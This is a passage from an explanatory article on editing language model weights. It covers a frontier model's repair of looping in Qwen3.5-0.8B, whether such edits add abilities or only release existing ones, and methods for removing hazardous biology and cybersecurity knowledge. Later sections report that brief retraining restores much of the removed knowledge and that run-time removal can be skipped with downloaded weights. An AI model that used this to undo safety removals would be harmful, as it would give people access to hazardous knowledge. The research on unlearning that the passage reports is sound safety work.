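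The remaining test is to apply the same method where the suspected obstacle is absent. If the method only removes that obstacle, it should have little effect there.

### The edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B is an Alibaba model with about 800 million weights. In its thinking mode, it is meant to work through a problem at length, write a marker that closes the thinking, and then give its answer. Often it never writes the marker or answers, because it repeats "Wait" and the same few lines until it runs out of tokens.

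Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab described a repair in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026. Weight-space programming is their name for having a language model read, repair or write another network's weights directly as numbers. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a Python session containing Qwen's weights and let it run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Astra had no access to gradients, which ordinary training uses to determine the direction in which to change each weight. Of the first 96 answers, 85 hit the 32,768-token limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

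Astra traced the looping to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. It changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each of those layers. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model's total.

Reports of the post describe the edit as subtracting the loop direction. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published weights with the originals and found that it goes further than that. If w is the vector a neuron writes and u is the loop direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is:

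w′ = w − 6(u · w)u

For example, if a neuron writes (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and u = (1, 0, 0), its component along u is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 would remove that component, but the edit subtracts 1.2, which leaves (−1.0, 0.5, 0.1), so the neuron now pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction. Syed also found that, in the original model, these neurons write 40–56% more along u on text that loops than on text that finishes. The edit therefore opposes looping most strongly when the model is looping, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token.

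The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The score on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. GSM8K (grade-school word problems) rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. These gains needed all 50 allowed batches. Astra's edits reached only 12.3% on MATH-500 with 10 batches and 14.1% with 25.

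When only finished answers count, the score is a product:

score = share of answers that finish × accuracy of those that finish

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) re-ran the unedited model with four attempts at each of the 500 problems. Only 6.7% of the answers finished, and all of those were correct. The model's low score therefore measured how often it finished, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the model's mathematical ability. The problems it finished were probably the easy ones, so it might not have solved all the others. After the edit, more answers finish and some are wrong. In Syed's run of Astra's weights, 67.8% of answers finished and 76.8% of those were correct, for an overall score of 52.1%.

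### A sampling setting and an off switch

Kundu repeated the experiment on the same model with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor, and wrote down the grading rules before the first run. In single runs with 10, 25 and 50 batches of 64 problems, Opus raised Qwen's MATH-500 score to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1%, respectively. After each batch, Opus received a summary of Qwen's average activations, an advantage Astra may not have had.

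Opus changed how the model scores its output tokens and left Astra's loop direction alone. In the longer runs it lowered the scores of tokens such as "Wait" and raised the score of the marker that closes the thinking. It also multiplied the final norm, the last rescaling before the model computes its token scores, by 0.6 or 0.68. Raising the temperature and the presence penalty, two sampling settings outside the weights, can reproduce this last change exactly. To pick a token, the software divides each score z by the temperature T and chooses with probability proportional to e^(z/T). If two tokens have scores of 3 and 0, the first is favoured 148 to 1 at T = 0.6, but only 20 to 1 at T = 1.0. A higher temperature therefore makes the model more likely to choose a less favoured token, which can take it out of a loop. Multiplying every score by 0.6 at a temperature of 0.6 gives the same odds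 as leaving the scores alone at a temperature of 1.0. It also strengthens the presence penalty, a fixed deduction for tokens that have already appeared, from 1.5 to an effective 2.5.

When Kundu tested the rescaled norm alone, the model scored 22.1% on MATH-500 with a factor of 0.6 and 20.9% with 0.68. This was about a third of the gain on MATH-500, and the norm accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval. The unedited model scored 19.6% at a temperature of 1.0, in a single pass over the problems, against 7.8% at 0.6. Anyone who can change the sampling temperature can therefore get part of the gain without editing the weights.

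Turning off Qwen's thinking mode is simpler still and raises the scores much more. Syed measured the unedited model at 41.0% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on GSM8K with thinking off. Most of the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% was therefore available without an edit. Astra's edit does not improve the model in that mode, where its MATH-500 score falls from 41.0% to 37.2%, a drop that chance could explain.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500 | Score | Answers at the token limit | Measured by |
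|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on, temperature 0.6 | 6.7% | 93.3% | Kundu |
| Unedited, thinking on, temperature 1.0 | 19.6% | 80.4% | Kundu |
| Final norm × 0.6 only | 22.1% | 76.9% | Kundu |
| Unedited, thinking off | 41.0% | not given | Syed |
| Gradient-found edit, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | Syed |
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | Syed |
| Opus 5.5's edit, 50 batches | 58.1% | 32.7% | Kundu |
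| Astra's edit plus a gradient-found edit at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | Syed |

The rows come from two separate studies that used different numbers of attempts, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Astra's 40-point gain also depends on the test conditions. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), attributes the gain to stopping the loops and, citing the blogger Curtis Pyke, adds that it shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. In Syed's runs with no presence penalty and a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored about 19% and the unedited model about 15%, including answers that the model wrote without closing its thinking. At 8,192 tokens, the scores were 24.0% and 15.6%.

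A larger token budget alone would not have exposed the hidden ability, because a model that loops, unlike one that is just wordy, fills the extra tokens with repetition. Tests for elicitation have to vary the mode and sampling settings as well as the token budget.

The edited models beat the thinking-off score by as much as 21 points, and this remaining gain is the best candidate for a new ability. It could also simply be the benefit of long reasoning, which the model couldn't get while it was stuck in loops. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves how the model reasons, while the gradient-found edit makes it stop once it is done. A fair control would let the unedited model use the same number of tokens in another way. The best combination uses 11,523 tokens per answer, enough for seven thinking-off answers of 1,536 tokens each and a majority vote among them. Syed reports no such vote, and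 chose the strength of the combined edit using the test problems themselves, so 62.2% is probably a little too high.

Two frontier models repaired the same fault in different places, which fits the obstacle account, since there are many ways to stop a loop. It doesn't show how well either model understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may have come from search rather than understanding, though such an edit can still release an ability or add one.

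### The same repair in 140 weights

Syed asked how small an edit could be if ordinary gradients were used to choose which weights to change. To make the training data, Syed had Qwen answer 7,498 practice problems four times each with thinking off. Syed kept 7,111 correct answers and rewrote them in the format of the thinking mode, with the closing marker at the end. Syed then trained only the weights with the largest gradients on this data.

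Training 140 weights raised the thinking-mode score from 15.4% to 39.0% at a limit of 4,096 tokens. Larger edits, of up to 139,750 weights, raised it to as much as 45.5%. Each edit took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 training examples were enough. Storing 140 values and their positions takes about 800 bytes, less than a paragraph of English. The model had also produced all the mathematics in the examples itself. The only outside information was which answers were correct, as checked by a program.

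The choice of weights mattered when only a few were trained. Training 1,398 weights at random positions gave a score of 16.3%, hardly better than no edit, compared with 42.9% when the weights were chosen using the gradient. With 139,750 weights at random positions, the score was 43.4%, as good as with any other way of choosing them. An edit the size of Astra's is therefore large enough that almost any set of that many weights can be trained to stop the loops.

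The core of the smaller edits turned out to be steering. Many networks have bias terms, constants that a layer adds whatever the input, but Qwen's linear layers have none. Some of the numbers that pass through its early layers are nearly constant all the same. One of them, in layer 2, averages −2.69 and varies by only about 0.07. Changing the weights that multiply such a number adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every token:

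b = Σ μ_c Δ_c

μ_c is the average value of the near-constant number c, Δ_c is the change to the vector of weights that c multiplies, and the sum runs over the near-constant numbers in a layer whose weights were edited. In the edit of 1,398 weights, 64% of the weights multiply one of four such numbers. Syed trained another edit on only the weights that multiply those four numbers, calculated the three vectors it was equivalent to (one for each of the first three layers), and added them to the unedited model while it ran. The model with the added vectors scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the edited weights and 11.5% for the original model. With so few problems, the difference between the first two scores is noise.

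The model could also already stop. Syed took answers that the edited model had finished and gave the text to the unedited model. In 94% of them, the unedited model assigned a probability above 50% to ending its thinking at the same point. It had never reached such a point on its own because it got stuck in a loop first.

### Where there is no loop to remove

Takehi and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model of 270 million weights that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian report on the post, gives their explanation that the model's errors in arithmetic and algebra did not stem from one local fault that an edit could fix. Kundu, using Opus 5.5 as editor, found a change of −0.8 points (95% interval: −1.9 to +0.2).

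This is what the obstacle account predicts, but Gemma is a weak control. It has a third as many weights as Qwen, comes from another company, and may have too little mathematical ability for any method to find. Two failed searches also don't rule out a useful edit.

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows a better comparison, within Qwen alone. It had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B separately for seven benchmarks. Changing 1,023 weights in the last layer raised the MATH-500 score from 8.35% to 37.80%. IFEval rose by 36.72 points, and SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 17.11. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on stored knowledge, the best candidate edits gained only 0.90 points on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and 0.24 on the medical questions of MedXpertQA. Astra discarded both edits. An editor that could add knowledge at will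 should have done better on these two benchmarks.

Their results also suggest that one obstacle limited performance on different tasks. The model Astra edited for mathematics scored 21.48% on SciBench, while the one it edited for SciBench scored 18.49%. New mathematical skill might help with science problems, but it would not easily explain why the same edit also added 12 points for following instructions. Removing a fault that cut off answers of every kind would explain both gains.

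The nine-billion-weight version of Qwen scores 97.70% on MATH-500 before any edit, which leaves little room for improvement, so the mathematics candidate's loss of 0.35 points is not very informative. The IFEval score rose by 1.85 points, or five prompts out of 271, and the SciBench score rose by 3.03. Hu and colleagues ran only one search for each of these cases, so the small gains need to be replicated.

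### Steering base models into reasoning

A more ambitious version of the elicitation claim concerns reasoning in general, rather than a narrow repair such as stopping a loop. Companies make reasoning models by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further to work through problems step by step. Venhoff and colleagues argued in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that this further training mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform.

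"Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When" sorted what reasoning models do into recurring behaviours, such as checking a result, and found a steering vector for each behaviour in a base model. The base model then wrote the answers, while a reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and at which token. Across several pairs of models on GSM8K and MATH-500, this closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models while steering about 12% of tokens and changing no weights.

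The 91% figure is the best case. More importantly, the base model had help from a reasoning model that had read the problem so far. Each time the reasoning model triggered a step, it added information, and some of the reasoning may lie in choosing the step. The experiment is good evidence that base models can carry out the individual steps, but weaker evidence that they can reason on their own.

Training with useless feedback removes that doubt about outside help. In an experiment cited by Syed, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, but gave the rewards at random. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have amplified habits the model already had. This result comes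 from one model, in a family that has repeatedly shown large gains from tiny interventions.

Syed's result with three vectors is a more modest version of the same finding. The vectors are the same at every token and need no second model for timing, yet they make Qwen's thinking mode usable. They raise its score only to roughly what the model reaches with thinking off.

### Can recombination produce anything new?

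These cases suggest a general claim, that feature edits can only elicit. It rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A feature edit only changes how strongly existing features are active.
2. The rest of the network stays as it was, so it responds in ways that its weights already supported.
3. Recombining existing features yields nothing new.

If all three hold, an edited model can do nothing that the unedited model couldn't.

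Steering with an SAE dictionary can only adjust existing features, by construction, but weight edits are not always limited in this way. Kundu had Opus repair a small network that was failing at MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. Success rose from 0% to at least 99.9% in all five attempts, but not because Opus repaired what the network had learned. In four attempts, Opus switched off the trained units and wrote in a textbook rule (push in the direction of motion), and in the fifth the rule overrode them. The skill came from Opus, as it does when a model writes a whole network from scratch.

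Something similar can happen in a language model. Skianis and Likas gave an editor the inputs for a task and a one-sentence description, but no answers. It built circuits for doubling a number and for adding 7 that worked digit by digit and scored 100% on numbers it had never seen. The unedited model, with sixteen worked examples in the prompt, scored 81–84% on these two tasks. Whether this counts as creating an ability depends on how narrowly one defines an ability. The model could already add 7 most of the time, so the edit gave it a new and more reliable method for a skill it already had. Each circuit took about ten million weights, and the edits badly damaged the model's ordinary language. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step, rose to 34 with one circuit and to over 750,000 with the other.

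The premise that the rest of the network stays unchanged holds for steering but not for those circuits. Some weight edits resemble steering in this respect. Syed's four-place edit changes stored weights but amounts to little more than three constant vectors. Whether the premise holds therefore depends more on what an edit computes than on whether the edit is permanent.

That leaves recombination, and as a general statement the premise is false. A computer consists of a few kinds of simple gate, and new programs need no new kinds. Even adding a constant can change what a unit computes. Take a made-up neuron that reads two features, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and fires when:

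x + y − 0.5 > 0

The neuron fires if either feature is present. If an edit subtracts 1 from its input, the condition becomes x + y − 1.5 > 0, and the neuron fires only if both are present. The edit has changed "or" to "and" without changing the weights. If no text had ever supplied that −1, the unedited model would never have computed "and" at this neuron. A dictionary of 131,072 features, the size used for Gemma-2-9B-IT, contains about 8.6 billion pairs, and most of them have surely never been strongly active together.

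No constant will make the same neuron fire only when exactly one feature is present, because the condition only compares the sum x + y with a threshold. A fixed vector only lets an editor choose among the functions that the later layers can already compute from a shifted input, so any part of a skill that varies with the problem has to come from those layers.

The limit disappears if the edit can change from token to token. If a chess engine raised, at each turn, whichever feature made a language model write the engine's next move, the model would play far better than it could alone, even though it already had every feature. The skill would come from the engine's choice of which feature to raise and when. Venhoff's experiment is a mild case of this, so it matters that the reasoning model supplied the timing of the edits.

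Whether a model "could already do" something depends on the conditions for testing the unedited model. If they include adding arbitrary vectors to its activations, then steering elicits by definition and the claim that the model already had the ability is empty. The claim has content only if a user could set up the conditions from outside, using prompts, examples, attempts and decoding settings, for instance. The test is then whether any prompt can put the network in the state that the edit produces, and often one can. Earlier research that Skianis and Likas build on found that worked examples in a prompt act largely through a single direction in the residual stream, nearly the same for every question, and that adding this direction without the examples reproduces much of their effect. In 89 of the 138 editing runs whose strategy Skianis and Likas classified, the editor's main strategy was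 to write that direction into the weights, so those edits store the effect of a prompt.

The claim that feature edits only elicit existing abilities therefore fits the cases so far, but may not hold in general. A counterexample would be a fixed feature edit that gives a model a skill at which the unedited model does no better than guessing, even after a serious search over prompts, worked examples, sampling settings and many attempts. The edits of Qwen3.5-0.8B fall well short of that, since turning thinking off already gives 41.0%. The distinction offers little comfort about misuse, because a released ability is as useful as an added one to someone who wants it.

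## Removing an ability

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen piece of knowledge or ability. Developers want to use it to remove hazardous biology, private data and copyrighted books. A model that stops answering questions about viruses after such a change may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it even though those questions no longer elicit it. The difference matters a great deal if anyone can download the model's weights.

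### Declined, suppressed or gone

When an edited model fails a virology question that it used to answer correctly, the edit may have changed its disposition, so that it declines to answer although it could. The edit may instead have suppressed the ability, so that the weights still hold the information but the model cannot use it even when it attempts an answer. Or the edit may have removed the information from the weights, leaving the model as if it had never been trained on the subject.

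The score is the same in all three cases. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that tests of a model's output can't verify whether an edit deleted features or merely suppressed them. The pattern of failures can sometimes help tell these cases apart. Guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%, so a model that scored 5% would probably be avoiding the right answers, which requires some information about which ones are right.

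Another check is to change the format of the question. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses an open-ended and a multiple-choice version of each test question. After an edit with CRISP, a method described below, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 2.1% on the open-ended versions and from 73.3% to 32.9% on the multiple-choice ones. The model could still recognise some answers that it no longer produced, so testing only the open-ended form would have made the removal look nearly complete.

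The ideal test of a removal is to compare the edited model with one trained without the material. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) did this on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. It measured the difference between the models' predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Methods that train a model to assign low probability to the forgotten text ended up 0.7 to 1.2 away from the retrained model. Methods that try to restore the predictions the model would have made without the data came within about 0.1. A model that never learned a fact still makes ordinary guesses about it, whereas suppression can make a model avoid the subject altogether. Few people can afford to retrain a large model for every removal, so researchers mostly use a less direct test, in which they briefly train the edited model further and check how much of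 the removed material returns.

### Clamping biology features

Researchers usually measure the removal of hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers check for damage to the model's other abilities with MMLU, the broad knowledge test that Anthropic also used in its steering study.

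Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, made an early attempt to remove knowledge using SAE features in two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They first had to establish what the models knew. Gemma 2B answered 560 of the biology questions correctly, but only 172 in all 24 possible orders of the four options, and the researchers tested removal only on those 172.

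To choose features, the researchers measured how often each one fired on hazardous biology text and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features that fired on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens. Of the rest, they kept those that fired most often on the biology text, and clamped each one to a fixed negative value whenever it fired.

A feature's value had to be negative for the edit to work, as one feature for natural selection and adaptation shows. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the unedited model gave the right answer a probability above 0.99, and setting the feature to zero changed nothing. The probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model chose a wrong answer with equal confidence. Its accuracy on unrelated subjects had not dropped even at −30. The confident wrong answer doesn't look much like lost knowledge, since a model that had lost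 the information should have spread its probability over the options. The edit's effect also depended on how the question was presented. It made the model fail on 19 of the 24 orderings of this question's options, but for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped up to 50 features at once and compared the result with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a few layers to disrupt activations on hazardous text while preserving them on other text. At similar levels of removal, the SAE edit reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, though it seemed to disrupt prediction of ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that SAEs or the method of intervening with them would have to improve a lot.

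A control experiment makes the role of the features less certain. Whenever a biology feature fired, the control pushed the model along a randomly chosen feature's direction instead of the biology feature's own. This made the removal much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, so the biology directions mattered in that model, but in Gemma 2B the random directions worked just as well. In Gemma 2B, the SAE may have mainly detected biology text, and any large enough disturbance may then have removed the ability.

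Run-time removal has since become less damaging. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) moved the activations of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, away from the representations typical of hazardous text. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. But like all steering, this method leaves the information in the weights, so anyone with a downloaded copy can run the model without the edit.

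### Writing the removal into the weights

The simplest way to make a removal permanent is to shrink the weights that read a feature. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this in image classifiers, with the rule:

w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here w is a weight in the last layer, c is the feature's contribution to the activation that w multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. A weight of 0.5 with c = 0.3 becomes 0.2 at α = 2 and zero at any α above about 3.3. Suppressing a "church" feature cut the classifier's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left its other classes mostly unharmed. This is an easy case because no later layer can compensate for the missing feature and the classifier has one dominant feature for each class. Neither condition holds for a subject such as virology in a language model.

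Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, edited language models with a method called FeatureErase. They trained Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up person's social security number, and then tried to erase those facts. For each SAE feature linked to a fact, FeatureErase uses the SAE's decoder to find the MLP neurons the feature involves most, then sets selected weights of those neurons to zero. They compared it with the older approach of zeroing all the output weights of neurons linked to the fact.

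After FeatureErase, the models failed about 80% of questions about the erased facts, compared with about 65% after the neuron edit. When the researchers rephrased the questions, these figures fell to about 70% and 25%, so the neuron edit had mostly blocked the original wording. The models also answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after FeatureErase, but only about 20% after the neuron edit. FeatureErase was the better method, but it still left a fair share of the facts retrievable and damaged some unrelated knowledge. The researchers had added the facts by fine-tuning just beforehand, and knowledge that appeared many times in a model's original training may be harder to isolate. None of the study's four measures tests the models after retraining.

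CRISP, from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, targets whole subjects. The method looks for features that separate hazardous text from neighbouring harmless text, for instance expert virology from general biology, where Farrell and colleagues had compared biology with Wikipedia. It first takes the features that fire on many more tokens of the hazardous text. Of those it keeps the ones with a high ratio:

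ρ = total activation on hazardous text / total activation on neighbouring text

A feature whose activations total 900 on the virology text and 30 on the general biology text has a ratio of 30. CRISP then trains a LoRA, a small set of added matrices, to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities: the strength of the chosen features on hazardous text, the change in the model's activations on neighbouring text, and the change in its activations on a few ordinary sentences about the subject. The last quantity helps keep the model's writing coherent. After training, the chosen features barely activate on hazardous text, and the model runs without an SAE.

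| CRISP, before → after | Hazardous questions (%) | Neighbouring questions (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3 → 30.9 | 76.8 → 74.1 | 61.2 → 60.3 | 1.24 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 55.3 → 29.7 | 55.3 → 54.5 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 1.07 → 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0 → 29.4 | 54.0 → 53.0 | 61.2 → 58.9 | 1.27 → 1.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9 → 27.3 | 39.0 → 38.0 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 1.05 → 0.81 |

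The biology results are more informative than the cybersecurity ones because Gemma had little cybersecurity knowledge to remove. On biology, CRISP lowered both models' accuracy most of the way to chance, and they lost less than three points on neighbouring questions. RMU removed slightly less from Llama (34.5%) and lowered its score on neighbouring biology questions by nine points. CRISP's main visible drawback is the drop in fluency, which was measured on prompts about the subject, including harmless ones. On those prompts, models treated with RMU sometimes produced incoherent text, while those treated with CRISP still produced readable sentences.

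CRISP selects features by when they fire, not by their labels. Two of the features it selected in Gemma were labeled as being about flowers and financial crises, but the first also fired on viral replication and the second on poisoning and terrorism. An engineer searching the labels would have missed both. Suppressing them may also affect how the model handles flowers or banking, which the benchmark wouldn't reveal.

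Suslik and colleagues provide an independent test on 18 concepts, ranging from Harry Potter to World War II, with less favourable results. On Llama, RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy on the removed concepts to 22.8%, while CRISP reduced it only to 36.9%. RMU also preserved more of the MMLU score. Both methods seriously damaged performance on open-ended questions about neighbouring topics. A model edited to forget Harry Potter, for example, should still answer questions about other fantasy novels as well as before. Across all the concepts, Llama's accuracy on such questions fell from 79.3% to 43.4% with CRISP and to 44.9% with RMU. The loss was much smaller on multiple-choice tests, which are the basis for most claims of precision.

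### What brief retraining brings back

If an edit has only suppressed knowledge of a subject, a little training on related text may bring it back, whereas a model that has lost the information has to learn it again. Suslik and colleagues tested for this using the approach from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). They trained each edited model on a small set of paragraphs about the erased concept, then repeated the multiple-choice test.

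| Multiple-choice accuracy, after edit → after retraining | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, for comparison | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| RMU | 43.4% → 56% | 22.8% → 70% |
| CRISP | 32.9% → 55% | 36.9% → 76% |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9% → 47% | 22.2% → 47% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% → 42% | 26.9% → 52% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7% → about 44% | 29.1% → 35% |

Retraining Llama restored about four fifths of what CRISP had removed and three quarters of what RMU had removed, so CRISP, the feature-based method, was no more durable than the older RMU. Gemma regained around half.

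Some of the recovery could be new learning, since the paragraphs are about the concept and may contain some of the answers. But the model in the bottom row of the table regained only six points in the same test, which suggests that the paragraphs alone don't teach very much and that new learning isn't the main explanation.

Abilities removed by other methods can also return with retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version edited with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy on hazardous questions, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and the one edited with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some versions resisted retraining, but they had lost most of their general ability, so a claim that a removal is durable also needs a test of general ability. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that isn't based on features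 and scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and preserved quality on the TOFU benchmark, but the forgetting weakened after a single pass of training on the forgotten facts.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) compares two kinds of retraining in a small controlled experiment on a model that had memorised a secret. Training on the secret itself brought it back within one to three steps, whichever part of the network the researchers had edited. This is weak evidence that the secret had survived the edit, because a few steps might teach a short secret to a model that never knew it. The stronger evidence is that a probe could read the secret without error from the edited model's activations before any retraining. However, after fifty steps of training on unrelated material, the probability of the secret was still below 0.003. A customer who fine-tunes an edited model for another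 purpose may therefore not bring back the removed knowledge by accident, although one toy experiment can't settle that for large models.

EMBER, the addition that made the removals in the table more durable, edits the embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens start with before the first layer. Suslik and colleagues suspected that other methods leave knowledge there, from which the model can relearn the rest. EMBER splits the embeddings into features shared by small groups of tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts the ones that belong to the concept:

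e ← e − δ Σ y_i z_i

e is a token's embedding, z_i is the direction of a concept feature, y_i is that feature's strength in the token, and δ sets how much to subtract. The edit touches at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. It can also separate two uses of a word: after the removal of Harry Potter, Gemma still answered questions about Prince Harry. Words that belong mostly to the concept fare worse. Llama without Valentine's Day could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

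The most durable combination, SNMF + EMBER, also removes feature directions from the MLP weights, but it finds the features by matrix factorisation instead of with an SAE. The edited model's general fluency barely changed, so it hasn't collapsed in the way TRIAGE warns about. However, Llama lost 4.6 points on MMLU and 16 points on neighbouring multiple-choice questions. The durability may also have another explanation. If the edit disrupts how the model processes the words in the retraining text, the model will learn more slowly from that text whether or not any old knowledge remains. Measuring how quickly the edited model learns new facts about the same words would help distinguish this disruption from actual removal of the knowledge. Suslik and colleagues add that the edit covers only English tokens, and that a knowledgeable attacker could in principle get around it on models like Gemma.

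### Leaving the material out of the training data

Instead of removing knowledge from a model, a developer can filter the hazardous documents out of its training data. The model then never learns the information, so there is no block to undo. The retrained models in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* are small examples of this approach, and researchers treat them as the standard that an edit should match.

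Filtering also has limits. Someone with the missing documents can still train the model on them or put them in the prompt. A capable model may also work out some of the missing facts from the harmless science that remains. And a filter, like a feature edit, can remove knowledge of neighbouring topics. If it throws out every paper that mentions viral replication, the model will know less ordinary biology, and the developer will only discover the mistake after paying for the training.

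The biggest practical difference is that filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists, or with a danger or privacy complaint that comes to light later. *Suppression or Deletion* calls retraining from scratch for each removal impractical at scale. An edit like CRISP needs only modest fine-tuning and a collection of texts. For hazards that a developer can identify in advance, filtering seems to better support a claim that the model lacks the knowledge, and edits could serve as a cheaper second layer for whatever the filter missed.

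### SHIFT and the biographies

Removal has worked best when a model only had to ignore some information, which did not need to be erased. In SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a person looks at the features a classifier relies on and switches off the ones that are unrelated to its task.

The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell from a biography whether its subject was a professor or a nurse. Marks and colleagues deliberately chose training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well by learning gender or profession. On balanced data, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%.

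SHIFT first estimates how much each feature matters. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so the method uses the slope of the classifier's score with respect to the feature:

effect of switching off ≈ −slope × activation

If the score for "nurse" rises by 0.4 for each unit of a feature's activation, and the activation is 3, then switching the feature off should lower the score by about 1.2. For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation. A person then examined the influential features, judged which ones concerned gender, and set those to zero.

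| Accuracy on balanced data | Profession | Gender (50% is ideal) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best edit of neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses the classifier handles least well. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which automated SHIFT to compare the quality of different SAEs, scores an edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For SHIFT without retraining that is:

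(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86

Retraining the classifier on the same misleading data, with the gender features still switched off, closed the rest of the gap. The person doing the editing had no balanced examples and relied only on the meaning of the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes an automatic method that did use balanced data to find the gender features. It reached the same 88.5% on profession but did worse on the worst group, at 62.9%. So human judgement added something the training labels could not supply.

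The test has since become standard, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reran SHIFT on three language models as a baseline for its own method. But it is a favourable case. The classifier chose between only two professions, people can easily recognise gender in a list of features, and the poor result for neurons comes from a model so small that its neurons may be unusually mixed. Most importantly, SHIFT only had to keep the classifier from using gender, not make Pythia forget it, and nobody was trying to bring it back.

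With feature removal, an engineer who controls how a model runs can make it ignore a recognisable property, or reduce its accuracy on a hazardous subject nearly to the level of guessing. In models of two to eight billion weights, removal lowers scores on broad tests by a few points and scores on neighbouring subjects by more. No published work has shown that an edit erases the information, and for most edits, brief retraining has shown that much of it remained.

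## Writing facts and skills into the weights

When an edit writes something into a model, one right answer shows little about what else the edit changed or whether the model can use the new material. Writing therefore takes more than one test to check, although it looks easier to check than removal because the model either gives the new answer or doesn't. Researchers have written in anything from a single fact to a complete strategy for a game, and the difficulties change with the size of the addition.

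### One fact and its neighbours

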